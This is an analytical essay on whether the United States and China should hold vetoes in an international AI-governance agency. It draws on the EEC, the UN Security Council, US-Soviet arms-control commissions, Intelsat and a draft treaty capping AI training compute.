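An AI agency could turn this practice into a rule, for example by letting a claim of vital interest stop a vote only if a quarter of the members supported it. That would discourage trivial claims, but it would protect a government with many allies better than an isolated one. Neither the United States nor China could be sure of getting enough support, so *p*, the chance of being outvoted on something vital, would stay above zero.

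### How much did the compromise slow decisions?

Many historians and political scientists hold that the Luxembourg Compromise paralysed the EEC until the Single European Act. Golub tested this with 1,262 directives that the Commission proposed between 1974 and 1995. The median time to adoption fell from 1,177 days for directives proposed in 1974 to 236 days for those proposed in 1978. It then rose, possibly because of Margaret Thatcher's long fight over the budget. The pace did not improve after the Act took effect in 1987, though the European Parliament's larger role may have added delay.

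This weakens the claim, which Tsebelis relies on, that more majority voting ended gridlock in the EEC. Koenig and Schulz (1997) found that majority voting shortened decision-making and that the treaty reforms had a substantial effect on efficiency. But their data start in 1984, as Golub points out, so they cannot show whether decisions took longer in the 1970s.

Golub and Ovádek examined 1,616 proposals from 1973 to 1976, the two years on either side of the Paris summit. Decisions did not become faster after the summit, although they should have if the veto habit had been delaying them and the summit had ended it. Golub and Ovádek think this is because the treaty's voting rules had been working all along. The result would look the same if the habit had continued, so their explanation depends on earlier studies, including Golub's, that found majority voting already made a difference.

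They also describe how ministers could restore unanimity without anyone having to claim a vital interest. The Commission based 21 farm tariff proposals on a treaty article that allowed a qualified majority, but the Council moved 19 of them to an article that almost always required unanimity. In one 1975 case, Ireland objected to lower duties on fish and obtained a 15% duty on mackerel instead of 12%. Like a permanent member using the double veto, the ministers changed the voting rule by reclassifying the decision.

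The research suggests that "paralysis" is an exaggeration, but it does not show that governments kept the veto for vital matters. Studies of how quickly laws passed leave out those that the Commission never proposed because it expected an objection, and Golub did not rank directives by importance. Many minor laws could therefore have passed quickly while a few important ones stayed blocked.

### The emergency brakes

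In June 1985 Geoffrey Howe, then British foreign secretary, was discussing a proposal that any government invoking the Luxembourg Compromise should have to explain formally to the other foreign ministers why its interests were at stake (Hansard). The EU's Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009, contains a stronger version of this idea. On a few subjects where a qualified majority can decide, one government can halt the vote and send the matter to the European Council, where the heads of government meet. These "emergency brakes" differ in what happens next:

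- **Social security for people who move between member countries.** A government must declare that the draft would affect important aspects of its own system. The leaders have four months to send the draft back to the ministers. If they take no action, it lapses.
- **Criminal law.** The draft must affect fundamental aspects of the objector's criminal justice system. If the leaders cannot agree within four months, nine or more members can go ahead without the objector.
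- **Foreign policy.** In the few areas with majority voting, a government can object for "vital and stated reasons of national policy". The ministers can then refer the matter to the leaders, who must decide unanimously.

The objecting country's leader can also refuse to agree in the European Council, so a brake still works much like a veto. But each brake covers a narrow subject, and a head of government has to defend the objection in front of the others. Governments seem to have used the brakes rarely, if ever, perhaps because the procedure deters weak objections or because ministers give way before anyone uses a brake.

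In an AI agency, a brake could send a disputed compute limit to the American and Chinese presidents, who could trade it against other issues, which their delegates could not do. If the dispute were over an order to halt a training run, the treaty would have to require the run to pause while the leaders talked, which would put the pressure to settle quickly on the company's government.

### Slovakia and the Russian sanctions

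Most EU foreign policy decisions, including sanctions, still need the agreement of all 27 members. In June 2025 Slovakia blocked the EU's eighteenth package of sanctions on Russia. It was objecting mainly to a separate Commission plan to end imports of Russian gas, which the other members could adopt by qualified majority. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, dropped the veto in July after the Commission gave him written assurances about gas, and the EU adopted the sanctions on 18 July.

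Britain had tried the same tactic in 1982, when it held up a decision on farm prices to get a budget refund. The other members could outvote Britain, so they did not have to bargain with it as they did with Slovakia. Limiting a veto to certain decisions does not limit what its holder can ask for in return. If China could veto only amendments to an AI treaty, it could still block an amendment it liked until the United States relaxed its controls on chip exports.

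### Vetoes by type of decision

The table below lists what the United States or China might fear from each kind of decision and how a treaty could address that fear without a veto. It is analysis and does not describe any government's proposal.

| Decision | What a great power fears from being outvoted | What a veto would disable | A narrower safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Tests that favour its rival's models | A common measure of risk | A right to use its own test if the agency confirms that the results are comparable |
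| Routine inspection | Theft of trade secrets, or more visits than its rival gets | Regular evidence that both countries comply | The same number of visits for each, with limits on what inspectors may copy |
| Challenge inspection | Harassment, or a search of a military site on a pretext | The main check on secret data centres | A yearly limit on requests, and a large majority's right to stop an abusive one |
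| Compute limits | A cap that locks in its rival's lead | Stricter limits as developers learn to do more with less compute | A minimum in the treaty below which no majority can set the cap |
| Findings of violation | A false accusation by a hostile majority | Any finding against the two countries or their allies | A report from the inspectors first, a right of reply and a two-thirds vote |
| Penalties | Loss of chips or markets, or a dangerous confrontation | Joint punishment, though governments could still act alone | A fixed list of penalties with an upper limit |
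| Budget | Rising bills for an agency it cannot control | Pay and equipment for inspectors | Last year's budget continues, and no member's share can rise by more than a set percentage |
| Admission of members | New members that side with its rival or, for China, a seat for Taiwan | Entry of countries that are building large data centres | Fixed criteria, such as UN membership and acceptance of inspections |
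| Treaty amendment | New duties that it never accepted | Changes to keep up with the technology | An amendment binds only the members that ratify it |

The safeguards are weakest for amendments and penalties. If an amendment extended inspections to a new kind of chip and bound only the countries that ratified it, the United States could stay out, and China would have little reason to accept it. The agency would therefore need both countries' consent in practice, and the other members would lose little by granting a formal veto. A cap on penalties would not remove the risk of a confrontation. The case for a veto is much weaker for the budget and for findings, where the table's safeguards address most of the two countries' fears and a veto could stop the agency from working at all.

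It also matters who has to carry out a decision. In September 2015 EU ministers voted to relocate asylum seekers among member countries, over the opposition of Hungary, Slovakia, Romania and the Czech Republic. Reestman and Beukers report that more than a year later hardly any member had carried out the decision. They conclude that the EU should not outvote a government that fundamentally opposes a measure and will not implement it, though they acknowledge that other problems, such as badly working reception centres, also held the scheme back.

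A veto would let the US government lawfully refuse to admit an AI agency's inspectors to a data centre in Texas. Without a veto, the government could still keep them out, but if a majority had voted for the inspection, the refusal would break the treaty and release the other members to respond.

### Is every AI question a security question?

A sceptic could object that vital interests cannot be reliably separated from ordinary matters in AI. A shared test might reveal how well a model can break into computer networks. An inspector might be a spy, so even the budget that pays for inspectors could affect national security. Either government could make a similar claim about any row of the table, often with some justification.

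The objection is right about a veto that depends on the holder's own view of its interests. The EEC's experience supports it, and so does the American reservation of 1946, which let the United States decide which cases were domestic. Letting judges decide whether a vital interest is at stake does not obviously solve the problem. World trade rules let a country restrict trade to protect its essential security interests, and the United States used this exception to defend tariffs on steel from its allies. WTO panels ruled against it in December 2022. The United States replied that they had no authority to judge its security, and appealed to the Appellate Body, which could not hear the case because the United States had disabled it.

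The objection is weaker against a veto that depends on the type of decision. If the treaty lets two thirds of the members set the budget, the United States can call the budget a security matter, but it still has only one vote, so nobody has to decide whether the claim is true.

Both governments could respond by demanding a veto over every type of decision before they joined. But the rival would get the same veto, so an American negotiator who wanted inspectors in Hangzhou would have a reason to leave inspections off the list of decisions subject to veto, even if that meant admitting inspectors in Texas. Governments in the EEC did not have to make this choice, because they could claim a vital interest case by case, once they knew which side they were on.

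An exemption for military sites would be harder to contain. Both governments would probably ask for one, and a company could then move a large training run onto an army base. Letting inspectors into such sites under tight restrictions, as the chemical weapons treaty does, would be safer than exempting the sites.

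## What would a veto shared by two countries look like?

An agency could have only two voting members, the United States and China. Neither would need a special veto, because nothing would pass unless both agreed. This is a two-key rule, like the one that requires two officers to turn their keys together to launch a nuclear missile. Between 1972 and 2026, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, used four commissions of this kind to manage their nuclear treaties. A draft AI treaty from November 2025 would apply a two-key rule to AI training worldwide.

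### The arms-control commissions

In May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. That December they set up a body to deal with complaints and work out details. The regulations of the Standing Consultative Commission fit on a single page:

- The Commission has an American and a Soviet component, each headed by a commissioner. The two commissioners take turns to preside.
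- Either commissioner can raise any matter within the Commission's competence, with or without advance notice.
- The Commission meets in private and cannot publish its proceedings unless both commissioners expressly consent.
- Each side pays its own expenses.

The regulations contain no voting rule, and a body with two members has little need for one. Either government could refuse an outcome but could not keep a subject off the agenda, much as permanent members of the Security Council cannot veto a discussion. The Commission also had no director or shared budget, so neither side could stop its work by blocking an appointment or withholding money.

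Later treaties had similar commissions. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined Russia and the United States on the second and third commissions.

| Commission | Treaty | Treaty in force | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission | ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | A Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk |
| Special Verification Commission | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | A new Russian cruise missile |
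| Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | START | 1994–2009 | Some complaints still open when the treaty expired |
| Bilateral Consultative Commission | New START | 2011–2026 | The return of inspectors after the pandemic |

The commissions were good at working out technical details and clearing up misunderstandings that neither government wanted to defend in public. In 1974 the first commission produced procedures for dismantling old launchers. The next year, the United States complained that the Soviet Union seemed to be testing an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles, which the ABM Treaty forbade. The Soviet Union denied it, but the activity soon stopped. In 1976 the Soviet Union admitted that it was late in dismantling 41 launchers, and it finished the work by June. Privacy probably helped, because a government could correct itself without admitting fault to anyone but its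 rival.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because the same kind of radar deep inside the country could help guide a missile defence. In the summer of 1983, American satellites detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory.

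The United States raised the matter in the Commission that autumn. The Soviet side replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted anywhere. The Americans did not believe this, but they could not outvote the Soviet Union, and the treaty gave no third party the power to settle the dispute. President Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that the radar was almost certainly a violation. The Soviet Union complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain, and in 1985 it offered to stop building at Krasnoyarsk if the United States gave up modernising those two. Washington refused because it considered its own radars legal and the Soviet one a clear violation.

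The dispute ended outside the Commission. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, wanted further arms agreements, and the United States would not conclude START while the radar stood. The Soviet Union let American congressmen visit the site in September 1987 and halted construction that October. In September 1989 it agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had openly violated the treaty.

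It took six years to establish what satellite photographs had more or less shown at the start. A majority vote could have put an official finding on record in 1984, though it would not have got the radar demolished any sooner. Delay would matter more for AI. If the United States suspected that a data centre in Hangzhou was training a banned model, and China replied that it was only running old ones, the two countries could still be exchanging statements in the commission long after the training had finished.

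### How the last commission stopped meeting

The INF dispute, by contrast, was never resolved. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned. The Special Verification Commission, which had not met since 2003, did not meet until more than two years later. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violating the treaty with its missile-defence launchers in Romania. The Commission met once more in December 2017 without result, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

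New START required its commission to meet at least twice a year unless both governments agreed otherwise. The commission last met in October 2021. The two sides arranged to meet in Cairo at the end of November 2022 to discuss resuming inspections, which they had paused in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia called off the meeting the day before it was due to start, amid the war in Ukraine. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, although Russia said it would keep to the limits on warheads. New START expired on 5 February 2026.

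The Security Council was able to act on Korea in 1950 because the Soviet Union had walked out, but a commission of two cannot decide anything when one member is absent, even if the treaty requires that member to attend.

### A draft treaty for AI

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full treaty text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if developers built it with present methods.

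Article III creates two bodies. The Executive Council starts with the United States and China as its only members. It sets policy and the budget, appoints a director-general and approves challenge inspections, and a proposal fails unless the members reach consensus. The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under the director-general, and each Council member can veto its decisions.

Article IV bans training a new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Some existing models exceed this limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about four times as much. Developers may train with up to 10²² calculations without permission. For runs between the two limits, inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing before it starts. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes.

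The paper compares the Executive Council to "the NPT's Board of Governors", presumably meaning the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. No state has a veto on that Board, so the comparison makes the draft look better than it is. The arms-control commissions are a much closer match, though the paper cites the INF and START treaties for a different reason, which is that each party does its own checking.

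### Which vetoes tighten the limits?

A veto protects the default outcome, and the draft has different defaults for different decisions. The table follows from Articles III and IV.

| Decision | If one of the two countries refuses | Effect of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The run cannot start | Tighter |
| Exempt a project, such as a medical system | The usual limits apply | Tighter |
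| Raise the 10²⁴ cap | The cap stays | Tighter |
| Approve a new training method | Developers cannot use it in runs above 10²² | Tighter |
| Lower the cap permanently | The old cap stays or returns | Looser |
| Withdraw approval from a training method | Developers can keep using it | Looser |
| Pause a run that shows worrying abilities | The run continues | Looser |
| Hold a challenge inspection | The inspectors stay out | Looser |

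The draft is strict about runs that developers declare in advance, where the more cautious country decides. It is much weaker once something has gone wrong. If the Technical Body ordered a Chinese company to pause a run, China could veto the order. China could also refuse a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site on its own soil, because the Council approves these inspections by consensus. The draft models them on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no single state can block a challenge inspection under that treaty. To make up for this, the draft relies partly on each country's satellites and spies, but Krasnoyarsk shows that satellites can find a suspicious site without settling what it is for.

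The veto over lowering the cap would also matter more each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If that continued, a cap of 10²⁴ calculations would, after two years, allow a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. The draft tries to prevent this by banning the research behind such gains. If some of that research continued anyway, the Council would have to keep lowering the cap to hold the permitted level of ability steady, and either country could block each cut.

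### Thirty days of silence

If waiting for both governments to agree would pose a security risk, the draft lets the director-general immediately change the training limits, the size at which a computer cluster needs monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. The change lasts thirty days, after which it needs the Council's approval.

Suppose researchers find that models trained with 3 × 10²³ calculations can help amateurs make biological weapons. On 1 March the director-general cuts the cap on training from 10²⁴ calculations to 10²³. The United States approves the change, but China neither approves nor objects.

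What happens at the end of March depends on the meaning of "consensus," which Article III doesn't define. If it means that nobody objects, the lower cap stays in place when China says nothing, provided the Council formally takes up the question. If it means that each member must say yes, the old cap returns, and China has vetoed the change without having to explain why. The second reading seems more natural, because the text says that changes "require approval" to remain in effect.

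Once the old cap returned, a Chinese run of 5 × 10²³ calculations would be legal again, but it would still need written approval from the American inspectors, who could refuse. China could then retaliate by refusing any American run above 10²². The two countries might settle on a lower cap after all, or each might block the other's permitted training out of spite.

The result would be different if the emergency measure concerned clusters. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips, a widely used Nvidia processor, outside monitored facilities. If the director-general cut the limit to eight and China stayed silent, owners could go back to 16 in April. No American inspector would be there to stop them, because unmonitored clusters have no inspectors.

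The director-general might try to reissue the order on day 31, which Article III does not forbid. China could presumably veto it, since the authors write that rapid decisions by the Technical Body must survive a veto from any Council member. But China alone could not dismiss the director-general for trying, because dismissal also requires consensus.

The draft would work better if an emergency limit stayed in force until a Council member objected in writing and gave its reasons. Both countries would keep their veto, but neither could undo a safety measure by ignoring it. Keeping the limit unless both members rejected it would be stronger, but it would end the two-key rule, because the director-general and one country could then impose limits on the other indefinitely.

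### Why only two countries?

Scher and colleagues give three main reasons for their design. The United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement would work without them. The treaty is easier to adapt if few governments have to agree to each change. And two rivals that do not trust an international staff can check each other with their own inspectors and intelligence services, so each gives up as little independence as possible.

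They do not think a pact between the two countries would be enough by itself. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else might catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They want nearly every state to join, and expect the two powers to persuade the others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, by imposing sanctions. The Council could grow to include other states with power over AI development. Each new member would get a veto, which would slow the Council down, but Article IV would still give only American and Chinese inspectors the right to approve training runs.

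### The states left out

France would have no vote on the limits, but its developers would have to follow them. By the draft's definitions, 16 H100 chips running at half speed would reach 10²² calculations in about 15 days. A French university with that much equipment could need permission from Washington and Beijing for a larger experiment, and would have to disclose its code and training data. The Council could invite France to join a debate but would not have to. A state that stayed out of the treaty could not legally buy the chips. Only Council members would pay for the regular budget.

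Some of the states left out have leverage. The Netherlands, for example, can restrict exports of ASML's chip-making machines. The Egyptian news site El Balad reported that when the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers met in Beijing in 2026, they backed a UN role in governing military AI, and the Dutch minister insisted that export controls were his own country's decision. It also cited John Gong, an economist in Beijing, as saying that European countries do not want to be outside the discussions on AI governance. A council of two that needed Dutch export controls would have to offer the Netherlands something in return.

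In 1963, a year before it exploded its first nuclear bomb, China denounced the test ban that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had negotiated as an attempt to preserve their monopoly. China might find it awkward to run a similar arrangement now. In September 2026, its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, welcomed talks with Washington and, in the same remarks, stressed the UN's central role in AI governance, Xinhua reported.

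Others might fear that the two powers would act together at the rest of the world's expense, since each country's veto would protect only that country. If they agreed, the United States and China could exempt their own projects from the 10²⁴ cap, tighten the rules for everyone else and choose a director-general who would not object. Their governments would also know a great deal about who was doing AI research and where.

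The authors accept that the treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but answer that the present race is worse, because one company might build a superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people. They also suggest transparency and narrowly defined powers as safeguards. If they are right about superintelligence, this is a strong reason to prefer their treaty to no treaty, but not to prefer a council of two to a design that gives other members some control. The treaty could require both powers and two thirds of all members to approve any exemption above the cap. The United States and China would keep their vetoes and lose only the ability to loosen the rules for themselves without other members' agreement.

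### The American–Chinese dialogue

The two governments have so far agreed on much less than this. In May 2026, Trump and Xi decided in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). The first round took place in September as part of their regular trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led it. At the summit in Washington later that month, the presidents agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

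Like the old commissions, the dialogue has two members and no votes, but it has no treaty to interpret. When the Americans complained about Krasnoyarsk in the old commission, they could point to a clause. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the two sides would define an "incident" and who would sit at each end of the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

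The two governments have not fully agreed on what to call the technology either. The White House said the leaders had settled on "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. After the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never conduct major military operations by itself. In its account, China called for keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. There is no agreed text, so each government can describe the agreement differently.

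The next round was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. By early December there seemed to be no public confirmation that it had taken place. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri had proposed in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a step towards common rules, but still far from the draft treaty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told reporters before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

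Attaching the dialogue to trade talks helps because the negotiators meet often and either side can offer concessions on tariffs or chips in return for progress on safety. But a trade dispute could end the AI talks, much as the war in Ukraine helped end the New START commission's meetings. In November the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips and China threatened countermeasures. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

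## Can a veto granted now be taken back later?

The other members of an AI agency might grant the United States and China a veto to get the agency started, and plan to remove the veto later. Some states accepted the UN Charter in 1945 with a similar hope. The same five Security Council seats still carry a veto, because each permanent member can block any Charter amendment, including one that would limit its own veto.

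### How to amend the UN Charter

The United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*, the part of the Charter on amendments, provides two routes:

- **Article 108.** Two thirds of the General Assembly adopt an amendment. Two thirds of the UN's members must then ratify it, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council".
- **Article 109.** Two thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members call a conference to review the Charter. The conference can recommend changes by a two-thirds vote, but these need the same ratifications.

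A permanent member therefore cannot stop a review conference from meeting, but it can stop the conference's changes from taking effect. Each country also ratifies under its own constitution, which makes change harder still. The US Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds vote, so 34 senators could keep Russia's veto in place even if all five governments wanted to end it. The transcript in the United Nations' *Intergovernmental negotiations on the question of equitable representation* records India's delegate complaining in April 2026 that binding limits on the veto would need an amendment, which a veto could stop.

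The Charter's drafters promised the smaller states a later chance to review the Charter. If no review conference had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, the proposal to hold one would go on that session's agenda, and a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven Council members could approve it. Both bodies approved it in 1955. The Soviet Union voted against it in the Council, where its vote did not count as a veto. But the Assembly set no date and left the arrangements to a committee, which met on and off until 1967, and the conference never took place. Governments had little reason to hold one when any of the five permanent members could block changes to the Charter by refusing to ratify them.

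The five permanent members have ratified one change to the Security Council. On 17 December 1963 the General Assembly voted to add four elected seats, which carry no veto, and the change took effect on 31 August 1965, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*. UN membership had more than doubled since 1945 as colonies became independent. China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, was the only permanent member to vote for the amendment. France and the Soviet Union voted against it, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five ratified it within 21 months, probably because they were competing for the new states' goodwill and gave up almost nothing by ratifying. India argues that the enlargement made the veto-holders relatively stronger, although by the Shapley–Shubik index each permanent member's share of the voting power hardly changed.

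One government, Taiwan's, has lost a veto. In October 1971 the UN General Assembly voted, over American opposition, to give China's seat to the People's Republic. The Assembly treated this as a question of who represented China, so the change didn't require amending the UN Charter. China as a state kept its veto, just as Russia inherited the Soviet veto in 1991.

Members that cannot amend a treaty can sometimes replace it. After joining the WTO in 1995, the United States and the European Community withdrew from the older trade agreement, so countries that refused the new rules would have lost guaranteed access to their markets. This worked because the two members that withdrew had the largest markets. The other members of an AI agency could hardly replace it without the United States and China, because the veto was granted to get those two countries to join.

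### Rival plans for the Council

Proposals to enlarge the Council have differed mainly over permanent seats and the veto.

| Plan | New permanent seats | New elected seats | Veto for new members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razali, 1997 | 5 | 4 | No |
| Group of Four, 2005 | 6 | 4 | Not before a review after 15 years |
| African Union, 2005 | 6 | 5 | Yes, for the permanent ones |
| Uniting for Consensus, 2005 | None | 10 | No |
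| Co-chairs of the UN talks, 2026 | None | 6 or 7, with long terms | Apparently yes |

As president of the General Assembly, Razali Ismail of Malaysia proposed a plan to add permanent seats to the Security Council. It included a review conference after ten years and urged the five existing permanent members to use their vetoes only on enforcement. Italy, Pakistan and other countries whose rivals stood to gain permanent seats organised against it. In November 1998 the Assembly decided that any resolution on Council reform would need the votes of two thirds of all UN members, and the plan never came to a vote.

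Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, known as the Group of Four (G4), support one another's claims to permanent seats. In 2005 they needed African votes, but an African Union summit that August refused to give up its demand for the veto. That month China's ambassador said that he and his American counterpart, John Bolton, had agreed to work together against the G4's plan. China objected mainly to Japan, while the United States supported Japan but did not want so many new members. None of the three drafts of 2005 came to a vote. The United States and China could evidently cooperate to keep other countries out, even though they disagreed about which ones.

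Governments have held formal talks on reforming the Security Council since 2009, under a September 2008 decision that the General Assembly renews every year, according to the United Nations' *Reform of the Security Council*. The talks cover five linked subjects, including the veto, but governments have never agreed on a single text to negotiate from. After 17 rounds, the Assembly renewed the talks again in July 2026. Business Standard's *UNSC reform process cannot be held hostage by divisive interests* reports that India's ambassador said most of the latest debates had repeated known positions.

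The 2024 Pact for the Future promises a more representative Council and more effort to agree on the future of the veto. A paper from the talks (United Nations, 2025) calls it the most concrete commitment to Council reform since the 1960s. That is a low standard, and the Pact sets no deadline and does not say how many seats to add.

The ambassadors of Kuwait and the Netherlands, who chaired the talks in 2026, proposed a compromise called fixed regional seats. According to a United Nations transcript from May, the Assembly would elect countries to these seats for longer, renewable terms, with all the privileges of permanent members, and states would periodically review the arrangement. The G4 rejected the idea the next month. An Indian delegate objected that members could not give a veto to a group without knowing which country would use it, New India Abroad reported in *India rejects proposal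 for third category of UNSC membership*.

In October, China opposed setting deadlines and starting text-based negotiations early, but spoke favorably of rotating regional seats, according to Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026). Such seats would not give China's rivals, Japan and India, a permanent place.

### Who is blocking reform?

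Since 1965, no proposal to change the Security Council has won the support of two thirds of the General Assembly, so no permanent member has had to refuse to ratify one. Enlarging the Council and removing the veto face different obstacles.

Some permanent members support enlarging the Security Council. Britain supports permanent seats for Brazil, Germany, India, Japan and Africa, and France considers it legitimate for candidates to ask for a veto too. In 2024 the Biden administration backed two permanent African seats without a veto. The Trump administration's position is less clear. Mail & Guardian's *The UN wants reform* (2026), an opinion article, notes that Trump's September speech to the General Assembly offered no plan to make UN institutions more representative.

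Much of the resistance to enlargement comes from countries outside the permanent five. Uniting for Consensus, a group of about a dozen states led by Italy and Pakistan, opposes any new permanent seat for an individual country. A Pakistani diplomat restated this position in October 2026, saying "the problems cannot be the solution", according to Geo News' *'Institutional paralysis'* (2026). Pakistan does not want India to have a permanent seat, and Italy has long opposed one for Germany. Both also argue that countries should have to stand for re-election, which is reasonable whatever their motives.

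Africa's 54 states demand at least two permanent seats with a veto and five elected ones. They oppose the veto in principle, but as long as it exists they refuse permanent seats without it, which they regard as second-class. In April they rejected transitional arrangements that postpone the veto question, such as the G4's offer to wait 15 years.

An amendment needs 129 of the General Assembly's 193 votes, so 65 states can block one. The African Group and Uniting for Consensus have about 66 members between them. The two groups disagree with each other, but together they could defeat the G4's plan even if all five permanent members supported it.

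Several groups in the April debate, including Uniting for Consensus, the African Group and the Caribbean states, wanted to abolish the veto, at least in principle, but the permanent members are clearly the obstacle. Russia called the veto a cornerstone of the UN and said that forced limits on it were unrealistic, and China called it a safety valve. MyJoyOnline reported that Linda Thomas-Greenfield, President Biden's UN ambassador, said none of the five wanted to give up their veto power, "including us". Governments that expect a refusal have little reason to draft an amendment, so the fact that no amendment has failed does not show that the five would accept one.

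African governments would rather abolish the veto, but in the meantime they spend much of their effort trying to get it themselves. If the United States and China had vetoes in an AI agency, India or the European Union might likewise ask for one instead of trying to abolish the existing two.

Some states are now trying to change how the Council applies the existing Charter. In March 2026 Liechtenstein and 14 other states circulated a draft Assembly resolution on the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain. The draft would treat a state as a party if it used or threatened force in breach of the Charter, or if it had a competing territorial claim with another state. But the Council would still be responsible for applying the rule, and Bulgaria, one of the sponsors, said the draft was not intended to limit the veto.

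### Would a frozen veto matter more in AI?

Germany and Japan have had larger economies than Britain and France for decades, yet only Britain and France have a veto on the UN Security Council. In AI, a list of veto-holders could become outdated much sooner. OpenAI was founded in 2015, Anthropic in 2021 and DeepSeek in 2023. Scher and colleagues estimate that if American and Chinese developers paused, others might catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A country without a veto could then have the world's most capable models, while one that had fallen behind could still block new limits.

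One reply is that countries rise and fall more slowly than companies. All the companies just named are American or Chinese, and the two countries have led for years. Training the largest models takes a huge amount of capital and many advanced chips, and new chip factories are slow to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips, announced a plant in Arizona in May 2020 and did not start volume production there until late 2024. If the two countries' lead depends on assets like these, a ten-year veto would probably still match the distribution of power when it ended.

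This is a good reply about which countries lead, but an AI agency would also care about which countries can train a dangerous model at all. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developers cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds a year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁵ calculations today would take about 4 × 10²² in five years, and many more countries could afford it. The agency would then need new members, and perhaps new rules, but the United States and China could still veto both.

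The reply also gives only limited support for reserving the veto for the United States and China, because the Netherlands and Taiwan control some of the assets that move most slowly and neither would have a veto.

### Intelsat's temporary arrangement

The United States once accepted a smaller vote in an organisation it had dominated. In the early 1960s it was well ahead in communications satellites and could have built a worldwide system alone. It chose an international organisation partly for the good publicity and gave up some control in return, according to Forethought.

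The agreements that set up Intelsat in August 1964 were explicitly interim. Votes were allocated by investment, and Comsat, the company that represented the United States, began with about 61%. Even after new members joined, its share could not fall below half. Important decisions needed Comsat's votes plus another 12.5% of the total, which required some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which other members could supply without Europe.

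The agreements required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, followed by a conference. The new arrangements were meant to be in force by 1970, but the talks lasted until 1971 and the new treaty took effect in February 1973. It based votes on how much each member used the satellites and capped any one member's share at 40%. A decision could also pass if no more than three board members withheld support, whatever their voting shares, so the United States could no longer block a decision alone.

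The deadline forced the United States to negotiate but not to agree. The interim agreements stayed in force until their replacement took effect, and the replacement had to be approved by states holding two thirds of the investment, so the United States could have kept its old vote by refusing. It agreed partly because it needed partners. A satellite link between New York and Paris is useless without a ground station in France, and European governments had accepted American dominance largely because it was temporary.

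An AI developer doesn't need foreign partners in this way, although it may need Dutch machines, Taiwanese chips and foreign customers. Intelsat also didn't have to satisfy two rivals, because the Soviet Union stayed out and in 1971 founded its own satellite organisation with its allies.

### The nuclear treaty and the IMF

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let five countries keep nuclear weapons for the time being, while the other members promised not to acquire them. Several governments did not want to make that promise permanently, so the treaty required a conference after 25 years to decide, by a majority of the members, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

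The five nuclear powers had no veto over this decision, but the conference extended the treaty indefinitely, as they wanted. It did so without a vote in May 1995, after more than a hundred states had sponsored a resolution in favour. In return, members got regular reviews, a statement of disarmament goals and a resolution on the Middle East. Members failed to agree on a final document at the 2015 and 2022 reviews.

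The non-nuclear states had a majority, but they could not end the five nuclear powers' special status and keep the rest of the treaty. Letting the treaty expire would have freed their neighbours to build bombs as well. A sunset clause in an AI treaty would be more useful if only the veto expired and the inspections and compute limits continued. Otherwise members would have to renew the veto to save the agency. If they let the whole treaty expire, no limits would remain, as happened when New START ended.

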